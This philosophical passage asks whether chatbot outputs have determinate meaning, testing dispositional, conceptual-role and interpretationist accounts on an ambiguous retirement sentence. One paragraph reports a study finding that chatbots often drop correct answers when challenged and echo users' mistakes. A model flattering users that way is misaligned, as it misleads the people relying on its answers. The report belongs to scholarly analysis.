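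Lewis calls the convention one of truthfulness and trust. According to a passage quoted in *Lewis on languages and language* (2009), to be truthful in a language is to "try never to utter any sentences" that are not true in it. To be trusting is to expect others to be truthful, and so to tend to believe what they say. *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks 2008) adapts this into an account of what one sentence means. For a sentence to mean that p in a population, people who utter it must ordinarily believe p, and people who hear it must ordinarily come to believe p if they did not already. Members of the population must also believe that this pattern holds, and expecting it to continue must give them a good reason to keep to it.

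Nearly every clause here mentions a belief, a reason or an attempt. A defender of the direct view would have to replace these with patterns of text to apply the account to a model without assuming that it has any of them. She could replace the requirement that the model believe p with a requirement that it be disposed to affirm p when asked, to rely on p later and to withdraw the sentence when a user shows that p is false. In place of trust, she could require that the model continue as if p were true when a user types the sentence.

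The requirement about reasons is harder to replace. People keep to the pattern because they expect others to, whereas a model keeps to it because of its training. Mallory says that, on widely accepted views, chatbots don't follow linguistic conventions at all. A model that meets only Lewis's other requirements is therefore closer to the chess program that Stone and Stojnić describe, whose moves accord with rules it doesn't intentionally follow.

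In *Language without information exchange*, Keiser (2020) makes a different criticism of Lewis, that he and others in Grice's tradition treat language as a device for exchanging information cooperatively, although people also use it to manipulate, to entertain and to perform rituals. Someone might say "North Korean archeologists have discovered an ancient unicorn lair" just to get a laugh. Keiser proposes that the relevant convention is one of using sentences to direct people's attention to certain contents, whatever the speaker's further purpose. This suits chatbots better in one respect, since many of their outputs are stories and jokes. The paragraph about the retiring chief executive may be fiction, in which case no real company exists for the model to be truthful about. But Keiser still defines meaning by the speaker's intention that the audience attend to something partly because they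 recognise that intention. A defender of the direct view would have to replace this intention too, perhaps with a tendency to keep the conversation on the same content.

Even Lewis's full account would not determine what the retirement sentence means on a particular occasion, because it concerns what sentences mean in a population. English speakers use this sentence for both thriving companies and thriving executives, and the convention explains why it has these two readings and no others. Horwich's theory has the same limit, because the regularities it describes concern how words are used in general.

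### Taking something for granted

Stalnaker defines presupposing as a disposition to talk as if one took something for granted and assumed that one's audience recognised this. This definition is more useful here because it applies to a speaker at a particular point in a conversation. In an example from *Presuppositions* (Stalnaker 1973), somebody asks who will win the next presidential election and is told "George McGovern". Both people presuppose that Richard Nixon will be a candidate, though neither the question nor the answer requires it. They presuppose it because of what they would say if the occasion arose. One of them might remark that Harry doesn't even realise that Nixon is running again, or argue that Nixon will lose because McGovern will win.

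The words "as if" matter as much as the disposition, because a speaker can presuppose something without really assuming that his audience believes it, and in some cases without believing it himself. When somebody asks Stalnaker about his baby daughter, "How old is he?", he answers, "She is ten months old." He speaks as if they both knew that the baby is a girl, although he can tell that the other person didn't. Stalnaker adds that presupposing, like meaning something, is not a mental act that a speaker can separate at will from his overt linguistic behaviour.

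That remark brings Stalnaker close to the direct view, but he doesn't hold it. He calls presupposition an attitude towards a proposition and explains it partly by speakers' beliefs, intentions and expectations. In his later paper *Common Ground*, he concedes that he had been vague about which attitude it is. Mandy Simons distinguishes his early dispositional definition from the more familiar one, which appeals to the common ground of a conversation. A defender of the direct view would adopt the early definition and deny that any attitude has to underlie the disposition.

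Stalnaker also observes that once a speaker has asserted something, he may presuppose it in the rest of the conversation until someone denies, challenges or retracts it. This suggests a way to find out what an ambiguous sentence contributed. Suppose a model follows the retirement sentence with "Her successor doesn't yet realise how healthy the business is." Because people use "realise" only for what they treat as fact, the model is proceeding as if it were already established that the business is healthy. If nothing earlier in the paragraph established this, the retirement sentence most likely did.

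### A procedure for choosing a reading

With these materials, one can state how dispositions might select a reading:

1. Fix the context *c*, the sentence *s* and the temperature. If the system writes out reasoning before it answers and can still draw on that text, the reasoning is part of the context.
2. List the readings of *s* that English allows.
3. Choose follow-up questions whose answers differ by reading, and decide beforehand which answers count towards which reading.
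4. Sample many answers to each question, starting from the same point every time, and compare how often each kind occurs.

The relevant quantity is *D(K | c, s, q)*, the probability that the model's answer to a question *q* is in *K*, the set of answers that count towards the company reading. The most direct question is "Who was in a strong position, she or the company?" Half the trials should name the company first, in case the model tends to pick whichever option comes first. A less direct method is to ask for a German translation. German has one verb for departing from a company (*verlassen*) and another for leaving it behind in some condition (*hinterlassen*), so the translator has to choose. One could also let the model continue the paragraph and look for remarks like the one about her successor.

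Suppose that in one version of the paragraph, the sentence before the retirement sentence is "Sales doubled in her last year." Asked who was in a strong position, the model names the company in 92 of 100 answers and the executive in 8. In Millière and Buckner's original version, where nothing earlier helps, it names the company in 55 and the executive in 45. (All of these numbers are invented.)

A hundred answers give only an estimate of the underlying probability. With 92 answers for the company, the true figure is probably between about 85 and 96 per cent. With 55, it is probably between about 45 and 65 per cent, so the model may have no preference for the company. More sampling would narrow these ranges, but if the probability still proved to be 55 per cent after a million answers, the disposition would favour the company only slightly.

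A defender of the direct view should conclude that the sentence has the company reading in the paragraph about sales, at least if the translations and continuations also support that reading. The 8 contrary answers would be mistakes about what the sentence means, much as a tired person might misdescribe her own remark. She should conclude that the sentence is indeterminate in the original paragraph, since it would be arbitrary to choose the company reading when only 55 of 100 answers favored it.

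The procedure uses only the text and the model that produces it. This is an advantage because, as Grindrod points out, the usual alternatives to intentions for fixing the content of context-sensitive words often appeal to features of the context that language models have little or no access to. The procedure also gives a plausible result for Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of flying mammals. If a user asked a chatbot which kind of bat it had just said could fly, it would almost certainly say the animal. On the direct view, the sentence is therefore about the animal.

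### Whether content comes in degrees

The proposal that content comes in degrees, as probabilities do, is difficult to make sense of. It would mean that the sentence in the paragraph about sales has the company reading to degree 0.92. If the company is nearly insolvent and the executive has two good job offers, the proposal seems to imply that the sentence is 8 per cent true. But the sentence describes one of two situations, only one of which obtains, and not a situation that is 8 per cent of the way to obtaining.

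It is more natural to treat the dispositions' support for a reading as a matter of degree, and to say that a sentence has that reading if the support is strong enough. Any exact threshold will look arbitrary, since nothing important changes between 89 and 90 per cent. But "tall" has no exact threshold either, and people can still be clearly tall or clearly not. In borderline cases it may be unclear whether a sentence has a determinate meaning.

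Temperature creates a more awkward problem. Suppose the answer depends on a single token and only two candidates have any real chance. Changing the temperature from 1 to *T* then changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P_T(\text{company})}{P_T(\text{executive})}=\left(\frac{P_1(\text{company})}{P_1(\text{executive})}\right)^{1/T}$$

If the model has a 55 per cent chance of naming the company at temperature 1, it has about an 88 per cent chance at temperature 0.1 and names the company every time at temperature 0. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers a 92 per cent chance to about 77 per cent. On this view, an engineer could make the retirement sentence determinate by adjusting the temperature, without changing anything in the network, which is hard to believe.

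A defender could answer that the strength of a disposition depends on the gap between the scores the network gives to the two answers before the software applies the temperature. In this example, the gap is about 0.2 in the original paragraph and about 2.4 in the one about sales, whatever the temperature. This response seems right, but it changes the view slightly, because the gap in scores then determines the content, rather than how often users would see each answer.

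Keiser notes that Lewis's approach doesn't require a population to use a single language, and that Lewis accepted a supervaluationist account of cases where usage leaves several interpretations open. On that account, a sentence is true if it is true on every open interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. In the original paragraph, the retirement sentence would be true if both the company and the executive were doing well when she left, and false if neither was or if she had never left. If only one of them was doing well, it would be neither true nor false. A defender of the direct view can therefore avoid appealing to degrees of content or concluding that the sentence is meaningless.

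### Dispositions to infer

Conceptual role semantics explains a word's meaning by the role the associated concept plays in reasoning or in guiding action, so it emphasizes dispositions to use the concept in these ways. The company reading of the retirement sentence supports the inference that her successor took over a healthy business, while the executive reading supports the inference that she had good prospects. If a model draws the first inference and rejects the second, it treats the sentence as having the company reading.

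*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) applies this kind of theory to language models. Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller's argument against models trained only on text assumes, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People think about things that don't exist, and often know little about what their words refer to. Someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O couldn't pick it out by its chemical composition, but can still think about it. They conclude that meaning comes from how concepts relate to one another. A model that has never seen an octopus or a bat would lack some of these relations, such as those involving how the animals look, but could have many others.

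They locate the relations in the geometry of a network's vectors, that is, the distances and angles between them and how they move when the context changes. Millière and Buckner explain that the evidence is a match between this geometry and human judgements of similarity. Even in older systems with one vector per word, the vectors' positions correlate with people's ratings of how concepts relate. Piantadosi and Hill add that these roles help cause a model's outputs, and infer that its utterances have a corresponding "semantic intent".

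A word can have a role in a system without the system intending to convey anything by it, and the direct view requires only the role. Millière and Buckner question whether the evidence shows even that, because conceptual role semantics has traditionally required concepts to combine and to support inferences. Two words can have similar vectors without supporting an inference from one to the other. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" might well be close together, since people use the words in similar sentences, but "The soup is cold" does not follow from "The soup is hot". Tests of which inferences a model draws are therefore better evidence of conceptual role than vector similarity is.

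Logical words suit the theory best, because they don't refer to things in the world. Many of its defenders say that "and" means conjunction for anyone disposed to follow these rules:

$$\frac{A\qquad B}{A\ \&\ B}\qquad\qquad \frac{A\ \&\ B}{A}\qquad\qquad \frac{A\ \&\ B}{B}$$

The rule on the left allows one to infer a conjunction from two sentences. The other two allow one to infer either part from a conjunction. A model follows these rules if it is disposed to affirm each half separately after outputting "Sales rose and costs fell", and to affirm the conjunction after affirming both halves.

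Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept for the sake of argument that the theory is right about logical words and that models follow these rules. They still deny that "and" means anything in a model's output, on the grounds that the rules are only a template until something specifies what *A* and *B* stand for. An AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, has the same structure. The 1 and 0 can stand for high and low voltage, bright and dim, or any other pair of states. Nobody would say that the component expresses the concept of conjunction just because it fits the pattern. On their account, "and" expresses conjunction only if what is on either side of it expresses a proposition, and they have already argued that nothing in a model's output does.

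A pattern on its own can have many interpretations. An AND-gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if low voltage does, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. A person's use of "and" doesn't have this problem if she accepts some sentences and rejects others, since following the rules for accepted sentences is different from following them for rejected ones. A model would need something that plays the part of acceptance. Affirming a sentence, relying on it and defending it against challenge might do so, at least when the model isn't writing fiction.

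The AND-gate objection to the direct view, however, depends on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's earlier argument that model outputs express no propositions. Someone who rejects that argument can say that "Sales rose" and "costs fell" have content, and that "and" therefore does too. A defender of conceptual role semantics could also say that all the roles together give the sentences their content. "Sales rose" is linked to "revenue", "customers" and "more than last year", whereas an AND-gate's input is linked only to its output.

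Another argument from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, directed at Lederman and Mahowald, also threatens this holistic reply. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly learn the same settings as a model trained on ours and produce the same outputs. The two models would share all their dispositions to produce text, including their dispositions to infer, but the words they learned would have different meanings in the two communities.

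It is doubtful that such a community is possible. If "rain" meant sunshine in English*, people would not write "Take an umbrella" after it unless "umbrella" had also changed its meaning, and the same goes for the rest of the vocabulary. Perhaps some coordinated change could preserve all the texts, and Saul Kripke's argument against dispositional theories of meaning raises a more general form of the problem. But this problem doesn't affect the choice between the company and executive readings. Once it is settled that the model's words are English, the dispositions only have to determine which of two ordinary English readings is correct.

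### Whether an answer reveals a reading or creates one

When an editor asks a journalist what she meant by a sentence, she can remember writing it, but a model has no such memory because it computes its answer from the text so far. If somebody replaced the model's retirement sentence with an identical one written by a journalist, at the same point in the conversation, the model would give the same answers with the same probabilities. Its answers therefore seem to show how the model interprets text, regardless of who produced it or how.

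The answers may still reveal something about how the sentence arose. When a network answers a question, it draws on its internal states for the earlier text, including those that led it to produce the sentence. If one of those states favoured the company reading when the network produced "in a strong position", it can also influence the answer. The network would go into the same states when given the journalist's sentence, but they would have played no part in the journalist's choice of words. An answer can therefore reveal an earlier selection only if the network made one, and the answer alone can't show whether it did.

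A defender of the direct view can reply more simply that the content depends on the disposition, not on any answer the model actually gives. When the model finished the sentence, there was already a 92 per cent probability that it would name the company if asked, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it.

The distinction matters most in the original paragraph. Before anyone asks, the model has a 55 per cent chance of naming the company. Suppose a user asks and the model names it. If the user asked again, the model might name the company 98 times out of 100 (another invented number), because its first answer is now part of the text. Answering has turned a weak disposition into a strong one. A defender should say that the original sentence was indeterminate and that the model, by answering, adopted a reading for the rest of the conversation. People sometimes do this too. A journalist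 who hadn't noticed that her sentence was ambiguous may pick whichever reading suits her when her editor asks, and sincerely believe she meant it all along.

In the paragraph about sales, the model might happen to answer that the executive was in a strong position. On the direct view, this answer is wrong about what the original sentence meant, even if the model sticks to it from then on. The view would be much less plausible if the first answer always determined what the sentence meant, because a system could then never misdescribe what it had said.

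But how a model is disposed to explain what it meant also depends on how the user asks. "You meant that she was in a strong position, didn't you?" may well produce a different answer from a neutral question. Stone and Stojnić cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that chatbots frequently abandon correct answers when users challenge them and often repeat users' mistaken assumptions. If agreement with leading questions counted toward fixing meaning, almost any sentence would be indeterminate, since the model would accept whichever reading the user suggested.

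The obvious remedy, counting only neutral questions, risks circularity. If a neutral question is one that reveals what the sentence means without influencing it, the definition presupposes that the sentence already has a meaning. A defender therefore needs a criterion that doesn't mention meaning. She could require that a question mention both readings or neither, and that the results stay the same when the order of the readings changes. She could also have the model translate or continue the sentence, since neither task mentions the ambiguity. The choice of question matters little if these tests agree, but if they disagree, she has to accept that the sentence is indeterminate or say which test has priority, and Lewis and Stalnaker provide no basis for ranking them.

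### Answers that need interpretation themselves

A follow-up answer is also text, so if the retirement sentence needs dispositions to give it content, the answer "the company was" presumably does too. One would have to ask the model what it meant by that answer, then what it meant by its reply, and so on without end.

This is not a serious problem when the choice is between two English readings. The answer may be vague or ambiguous in other ways, but it lacks the ambiguity that prompted the question. For example, "The company was in a strong position" is clearly about the company, not the executive. The chain can stop as soon as it reaches an answer whose standing meaning distinguishes the two readings.

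This reply assumes that the words of the answer already have their English meanings. If "the company" had no meaning, a tendency to output it would no more support the company reading than a tendency to output "xyz" would. Dispositions to produce text can therefore select a reading only if something else, such as conventions or the history of the words, supplies the candidates. On a modest version of the direct view, dispositions only select among readings that a public language allows. On a more ambitious version, they also give the words their standing meanings.

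The modest version fills a gap in Stone and Stojnić's account. On their account, the rules of English allow two structures for the retirement sentence, and dispositions could determine which one it has without any appeal to intentions. The modest version is also consistent with their verdict on the Thatcher sentence, because dispositions can select only among readings that English allows.

The ambitious version risks circularity. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, faces a similar problem in a theory about people. He argues that the contents of our beliefs depend partly on our dispositions to do things with meaningful sentences of a public language, and he recognises that this raises the question of what makes those sentences meaningful. He can also appeal to the contents of perceptions and to actions other than speech, which a system that only reads and writes doesn't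 have. A defender of the ambitious version could say that all of a model's words acquire their meanings together, from the whole pattern, as conceptual role semantics suggests. But then she has to explain why that pattern is about companies at all, which is the difficulty that English* was meant to show.

### Evidence of content and what content consists in

Even the modest version can be understood in two ways. Dispositions might be evidence of a reading that something else determines, as a thermometer's display is evidence of the temperature, or they might be what makes the reading correct. Both views lead to the same procedure and usually the same verdict, so telling them apart requires cases in which they would differ.

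Suppose a journalist writes the retirement sentence with the executive reading in mind, as a private dig at a woman who ruined the company and found a better job. The journalist plans to tell anyone who asks that she meant the company. All her answers would favour the company reading, but most people would say that she meant the executive one and would be lying. So, at least for speaker meaning, dispositions to answer questions are only evidence of what is meant. Someone who thinks dispositions constitute meaning could reply that her other dispositions favour the executive reading. She might confide in a friend, or be pleased when a colleague gets the joke.

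Developers could produce something similar by training a model to answer "the company" whenever anybody asks about a sentence of this form. If the model's translations and continuations still favoured the executive reading, both sides could agree that the trained answers were misleading. They would disagree if the developers also changed the translations, the continuations and every other relevant disposition. Someone who takes dispositions to constitute content would say that the sentence now has the company reading, while someone who takes them to be evidence would look for what they are evidence of, such as an internal state that favoured one structure while the network was producing the sentence. If there is no such state, and nothing in the history of the words selects a reading either, then on the evidential view the sentence has no determinate reading, even if the model answers "the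 company" 100 times out of 100.

Stalnaker's definition is a precedent for the stronger claim, since on his account presupposing something just is having the right disposition. But his examples are about people who have beliefs about each other, and these beliefs explain why they have the disposition. A defender of the stronger claim needs a reason to think the disposition would be enough without the beliefs. The best reason is that content determines how later text bears on earlier text. For example, a later remark that the company was insolvent contradicts the retirement sentence only on the company reading. If a model consistently withdraws the sentence on learning of the insolvency, and otherwise goes on to describe a thriving business, the company reading makes its outputs fit together, while the executive reading leaves the withdrawals unexplained. Interpretationists use the same kind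 of fit to argue that a system has beliefs and intentions, so a defender of the direct view also has to explain why it should support attributing content to the text but not a mind to the system.

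## The view that models have intentions because they behave as if they did

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them makes good enough sense of its behaviour. If the best explanation of what a chatbot does is that it meant to tell its reader the company was doing well, then it did mean to, and the retirement sentence has the reading about the company for the same reason a journalist's would. An interpretationist can therefore accept Stone and Stojnić's claims that chatbot talk is meaningful and that meaning requires communicative intentions, and reject their third claim, that chatbots have no such intentions.

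### What an interpreter starts from

Donald Davidson gave the view its best-known form in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). He imagines somebody trying to understand a speaker whose language she doesn't know. She starts with which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. She can't start with his beliefs, because she would need to understand his words to discover most of them, or with the meanings of his words, because what he says depends on what he believes. If he accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it when it isn't, she has some reason to think it means that it is raining.

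She can draw this conclusion only if he is usually right about the weather. Otherwise "Es regnet" might mean that the sun is shining, and he might be wrong every time he says it. Davidson therefore requires charity, which means interpreting a speaker so that he comes out mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He considered charity more than a useful method. Cappelen and Dever (2025) explain in *Going Whole Hog* that he held beliefs to be mostly true by nature, because a mistake is possible only against a background of widespread success.

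David Lewis replied in 1974 with a different version. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) compares it with Davidson's. Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis's interpreter may therefore use facts about Karl's brain, whereas Davidson's may use only behaviour. Lewis's principle of charity also differs from Davidson's, in that the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for somebody with his evidence and upbringing, even if some of the beliefs are false. These beliefs and desires should also give Karl good reasons for what he does.

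Daniel Dennett's version of this view sets the weakest conditions for having intentions. To predict a chess computer's next move, one can ignore its circuits and ask what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and thinks a system has beliefs and desires if the stance reliably predicts what it does. He once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was accurate and useful to an opponent, although nothing in the program corresponded to that sentence, because the tendency came from many other features working together.

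So an interpretationist doesn't need to find an inner sentence that spells out the intention. She also doesn't need to know whether the system is conscious, because her procedure doesn't depend on what it feels like to be that system. Lederman and Mahowald point out that ancient people correctly credited one another with beliefs despite being badly wrong about human biology.

Language models suit Lewis's version surprisingly well. Nobody knows every physical fact about a person, but Chalmers notes that researchers can know nearly everything about the computations in a network. Language models suit Davidson's version less well, because his interpreter watches a speaker respond to rain that both can see, while a chatbot mostly responds to text. An interpreter who relied on text alone would have to assume that the words were English, though the history of the words might justify that assumption.

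### From dispositions to intentions

Suppose again that the sentence before the retirement sentence is "Sales doubled in her last year." An interpreter might take the model to believe that the company had prospered and to intend to tell the reader so. The interpreter would then expect the model's answers, translations and withdrawals all to fit the company reading.

On the direct dispositional view, which uses the same evidence, the dispositions fix the content by themselves. For an interpretationist, the dispositions make it true that the model has an intention, and the intention fixes the content. An interpretationist can therefore accept the first premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, that words have literal meaning only if their producer has the right attitudes, and reject the second, that models lack those attitudes.

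Appealing to intentions helps with the case of the journalist who plans to deny her private dig at the chief executive. An interpreter can treat her denials as lies, because her pleasure when a colleague gets the joke makes more sense if she meant the chief executive. The interpreter doesn't have to decide beforehand whether answers count for more than translations or continuations, and can look for the attitudes that make the most sense of all the behavior together.

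A defender of this view needs evidence of an intention directed at an audience, not just of a preference for one reading. If a user replied, "So she landed on her feet?", a model that intended to communicate something about the company should notice the misunderstanding and correct it. If the user already knew about the company, the model should move on. A model that answered "Exactly!" to any interpretation the user offered would provide little evidence of such an intention.

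An intentionalist might object that this is circular, because the interpreter reads "the company was" as English in order to discover the intentions that are supposed to give the model's words their meaning. But Davidson and Lewis work out the attitudes and the meanings together, rather than establishing the attitudes first, and keep whichever combination best fits the evidence.

### Names that nobody has used before

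Lederman and Mahowald offer a reason to think that models have intentions, and it doesn't depend on ambiguous sentences. They accept that the name "Shakespeare" can have derived meaning when a model uses it, as it does in a photocopy. But a model can also make up a name. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to pick a historical person and give them an invented, unrelated name. ChatGPT had to use that name to state only facts about the person, never revealing who it was, so that the user could guess.

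ChatGPT described a "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and played a critical role in the French Revolution. Starlight joined the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If the model did what they asked, nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre in its training texts, so the name could not have inherited its reference from those texts.

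Those texts do at least mention Robespierre. In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model has to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name parts of it, and describe it using the names. It might draw a boat (an example invented here), call the crooked mast "Pell" and add that Pell leans to the left. "Pell" would then refer to something that didn't exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald don't report testing this, but they expect models to manage it because earlier work had shown that models could draw pictures using code and pick out their parts.

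If the training texts don't supply the reference, perhaps some person's intentions do. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rate a model's answers, its designers, its user and its readers. They reject the first three for the same reasons they give against tracing the meaning of ordinary outputs to these people. They find an appeal to readers more promising, but the croaking frog is still a problem for it.

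On Kripke's theory, whoever introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. The new names are easy to explain if the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Anyone who denies that models have intentions must either find another theory of how names begin or deny that these names refer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that this problem provides some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They don't claim to have proved it, and they have some sympathy for the view that most model text has derived meaning while the invented names don't refer. They also stress that having attitudes in this sense requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence, and on many philosophical views spiders and fish have them.

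The first example is less convincing than the second. Most of the facts about Marion Starlight also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. The model might well reject "Saint-Just" as a guess. But unless something in the network had already picked out Robespierre, the model would be choosing him only at that point, and the name would not have referred to him all along.

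The mast doesn't have this problem, because the user can see it in the picture. But English already has a convention for introducing names, by which "Call the crooked mast Pell" gives the name to whatever fits the description. If the other words in the sentence have their English meanings, this convention might give "Pell" a reference without any intention, much as Stone and Stojnić's rules are meant to do for "she". This would be a new theory of how names begin, which is what Lederman and Mahowald ask their opponents for, but a fairly modest one. The invented names therefore add a little to the case for intentions.

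### What counts as a good explanation

Interpretationists think that a system has attitudes only if attributing them explains its behavior well, so it isn't enough that somebody finds the attribution natural. Lederman and Mahowald require the explanation to be accurate, to make predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and to be easy to use. An apple's supposed desire to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will fall, because our only evidence of the desire is the fall itself. A friend's desire for coffee, by contrast, lets us predict that she will buy a cup, stop after several and probably want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would describe her behavior more accurately, but it would be too hard to use for these predictions.

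Interpretationists apply the same test to a model that has read that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the model might output that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. One could in principle explain these outputs from the network's settings, but it is far easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Attributing a belief can also help when the model has invented a fact. If it outputs without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would stop being useful, and if its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

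An experiment that Chalmers describes gives mixed results on this test. In 2022 Meng and colleagues altered part of the model GPT-J so that it gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if it believed the tower was there. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person with that belief would. GPT-J is far weaker than current models, so the experiment isn't much evidence about what they believe, but it shows that attributing a belief to a model can fit its behavior in some circumstances and not in others.

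An interpreter also has to work out what the model wants. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if the model has any implicit intention, that intention is to predict the missing token. For interpretationists, the training task doesn't settle this, because they attribute whichever desire lets them best predict the model's behaviour. It is hard to predict behaviour from a desire to predict tokens, since the interpreter would already have to know which tokens were likely. An interpreter who attributes a desire to help the user can immediately predict that the model will answer the question and explain the answer again if the user is confused.

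Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether models converse for reasons, as people do when they ask a question because they want to know the answer. He proposes that a model's only desire is to play a "chat game" by producing suitable replies. On this interpretation, a model that outputs the retirement sentence does not want anyone to believe anything about the company. This desire is hard to distinguish from a desire to inform when the model only chats, because both lead to much the same replies.

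In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine models' internal representations and their dispositions to act, and find the evidence about the dispositions inconclusive. This matters for intentions because an intention has to guide what a system does, and a network could represent a company's finances without intending to tell anybody about them.

### Arguing from answers to intentions

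Cappelen and Dever defend a much stronger conclusion by a different route. They start from what they regard as simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and a user replies that Gareth Evans did, it acknowledges the mistake. They then argue that a system that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that whatever knows things has beliefs. In their view, answering is also an action, actions have intentions behind them, and anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that their position is nevertheless neutral on consciousness.

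Cappelen and Dever use behaviour as evidence of beliefs, but they don't claim that having beliefs consists in behaving in certain ways, so they are not interpretationists. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be standing there too. In the same way, they think a correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge. Someone who accepts that Claude has answered "Madrid" but denies that it knows the capital of Spain needs a reason to treat Claude differently from a person.

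Sceptics have a reason to doubt that this behaviour shows intentions, because developers trained these models on text by people who had intentions. One would therefore expect the outputs to look like the products of intentions whether or not the models had any. Similarly, seeing Jones with his knife would be much weaker evidence of murder if a film crew were shooting a crime drama in the house. A sceptic may also deny that users simply observe a chatbot answering. Mallory, for example, would say that they observe text and imagine a character who answers.

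Imitation is less of a problem for interpretationists. If a system's behaviour fits certain attitudes well enough in enough situations, they don't think there is a further fact about whether it really has them. For example, someone who imitated a chess grandmaster well enough to regularly beat other grandmasters would be good at chess.

Chalmers has also proposed a way to describe models without settling this dispute. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers is defining a new term, not offering a theory of what belief is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems people chat with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

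By the same definition, a model could have a quasi-intention to convey the company reading. But this wouldn't satisfy an intentionalist, who thinks content requires real intentions. Anyone who replies that quasi-intentions are enough is close to the direct dispositional view, since a quasi-intention is by definition just a pattern of behaviour.

### Blockhead

The standard objection to interpretationism comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine that philosophers now call Blockhead. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever somebody types, the machine looks up a conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but most people would say it understood nothing. Block thought the only intelligence involved was that of the programmers.

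Language models are not Blockheads. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite evidence that models produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. If just ten words made sense at each point in a conversation, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations of 100 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No network could store them all, so a model must handle most conversations by some more general method.

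But this doesn't answer the objection, because Block is attacking the claim that the right behaviour is enough for having a mind. His objection needs only one possible system that behaves correctly and has no mind. Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA, the early chatbot, has no attitudes because we can predict its mistakes better by supposing that it is a lookup table. That works for ELIZA, but by stipulation Blockhead doesn't make such mistakes, and its table is far too large for anyone to predict with. By their three standards, Blockhead seems to have beliefs and intentions.

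Some philosophers might accept this. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a system can have a conscious, intelligent mind if its inputs and outputs are organised like those of a human brain, whatever goes on inside. Lewis can give a less drastic reply, because his interpreter can look inside the machine. She could require the same internal states to help produce many different pieces of behaviour, as a belief does, whereas each entry in Blockhead's table is used in only one conversation. This reply drops the idea that internal workings never matter, but it doesn't require an inner sentence for each belief. Cappelen and Dever have the easiest reply, since the possibility of Blockhead shows only that behavioural evidence can mislead.

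Blockhead is less troubling for the narrower question of what an output means. If it printed "A bat is stuck in the window", the sentence could have the meaning the programmer had in mind when she added it to the table. No programmer wrote a language model's new sentences in advance, so they can't get their meaning this way.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

A person who writes the retirement sentence usually asserts it, meaning she puts it forward as true and can expect complaints if it isn't. According to *AI assertion*, a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model straight out of pre-training fails the first condition, because its function is only to continue text. Training for accuracy might supply the descriptive function, but it is less clear how a user could sanction a chatbot.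 She can stop using it, but that is a sanction only if losing her trust matters to the chatbot in some way.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, addresses the dispute by asking who is responsible for what a chatbot says. He argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy for someone else doesn't solve the problem, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. This leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak and broadening the concept of responsibility. A compromise is to say that chatbots make proto-assertions, like those of a child still learning what it means to vouch for a claim.

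None of this settles whether the retirement sentence has a determinate reading. A young child who says "Doggy gone" may be unable to vouch for anything, but she can still mean the dog and not the cat. An interpretationist could likewise say that a chatbot intended the company reading but asserted nothing.

### Stable aims and longer tasks

In their 2024 introduction, Millière and Buckner raise a different doubt. Human intentions are fairly stable and fit into a larger body of aims. A journalist who means the company reading probably also wants to inform her readers, keep her job and avoid a correction. These aims explain why she chose the sentence and what she will do if someone challenges it. A small change in the prompt may change both a chatbot's apparent aims and the character it seems to be playing. But stability comes in degrees, and an interpreter can recognise a short-lived intention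 if enough behaviour fits it.

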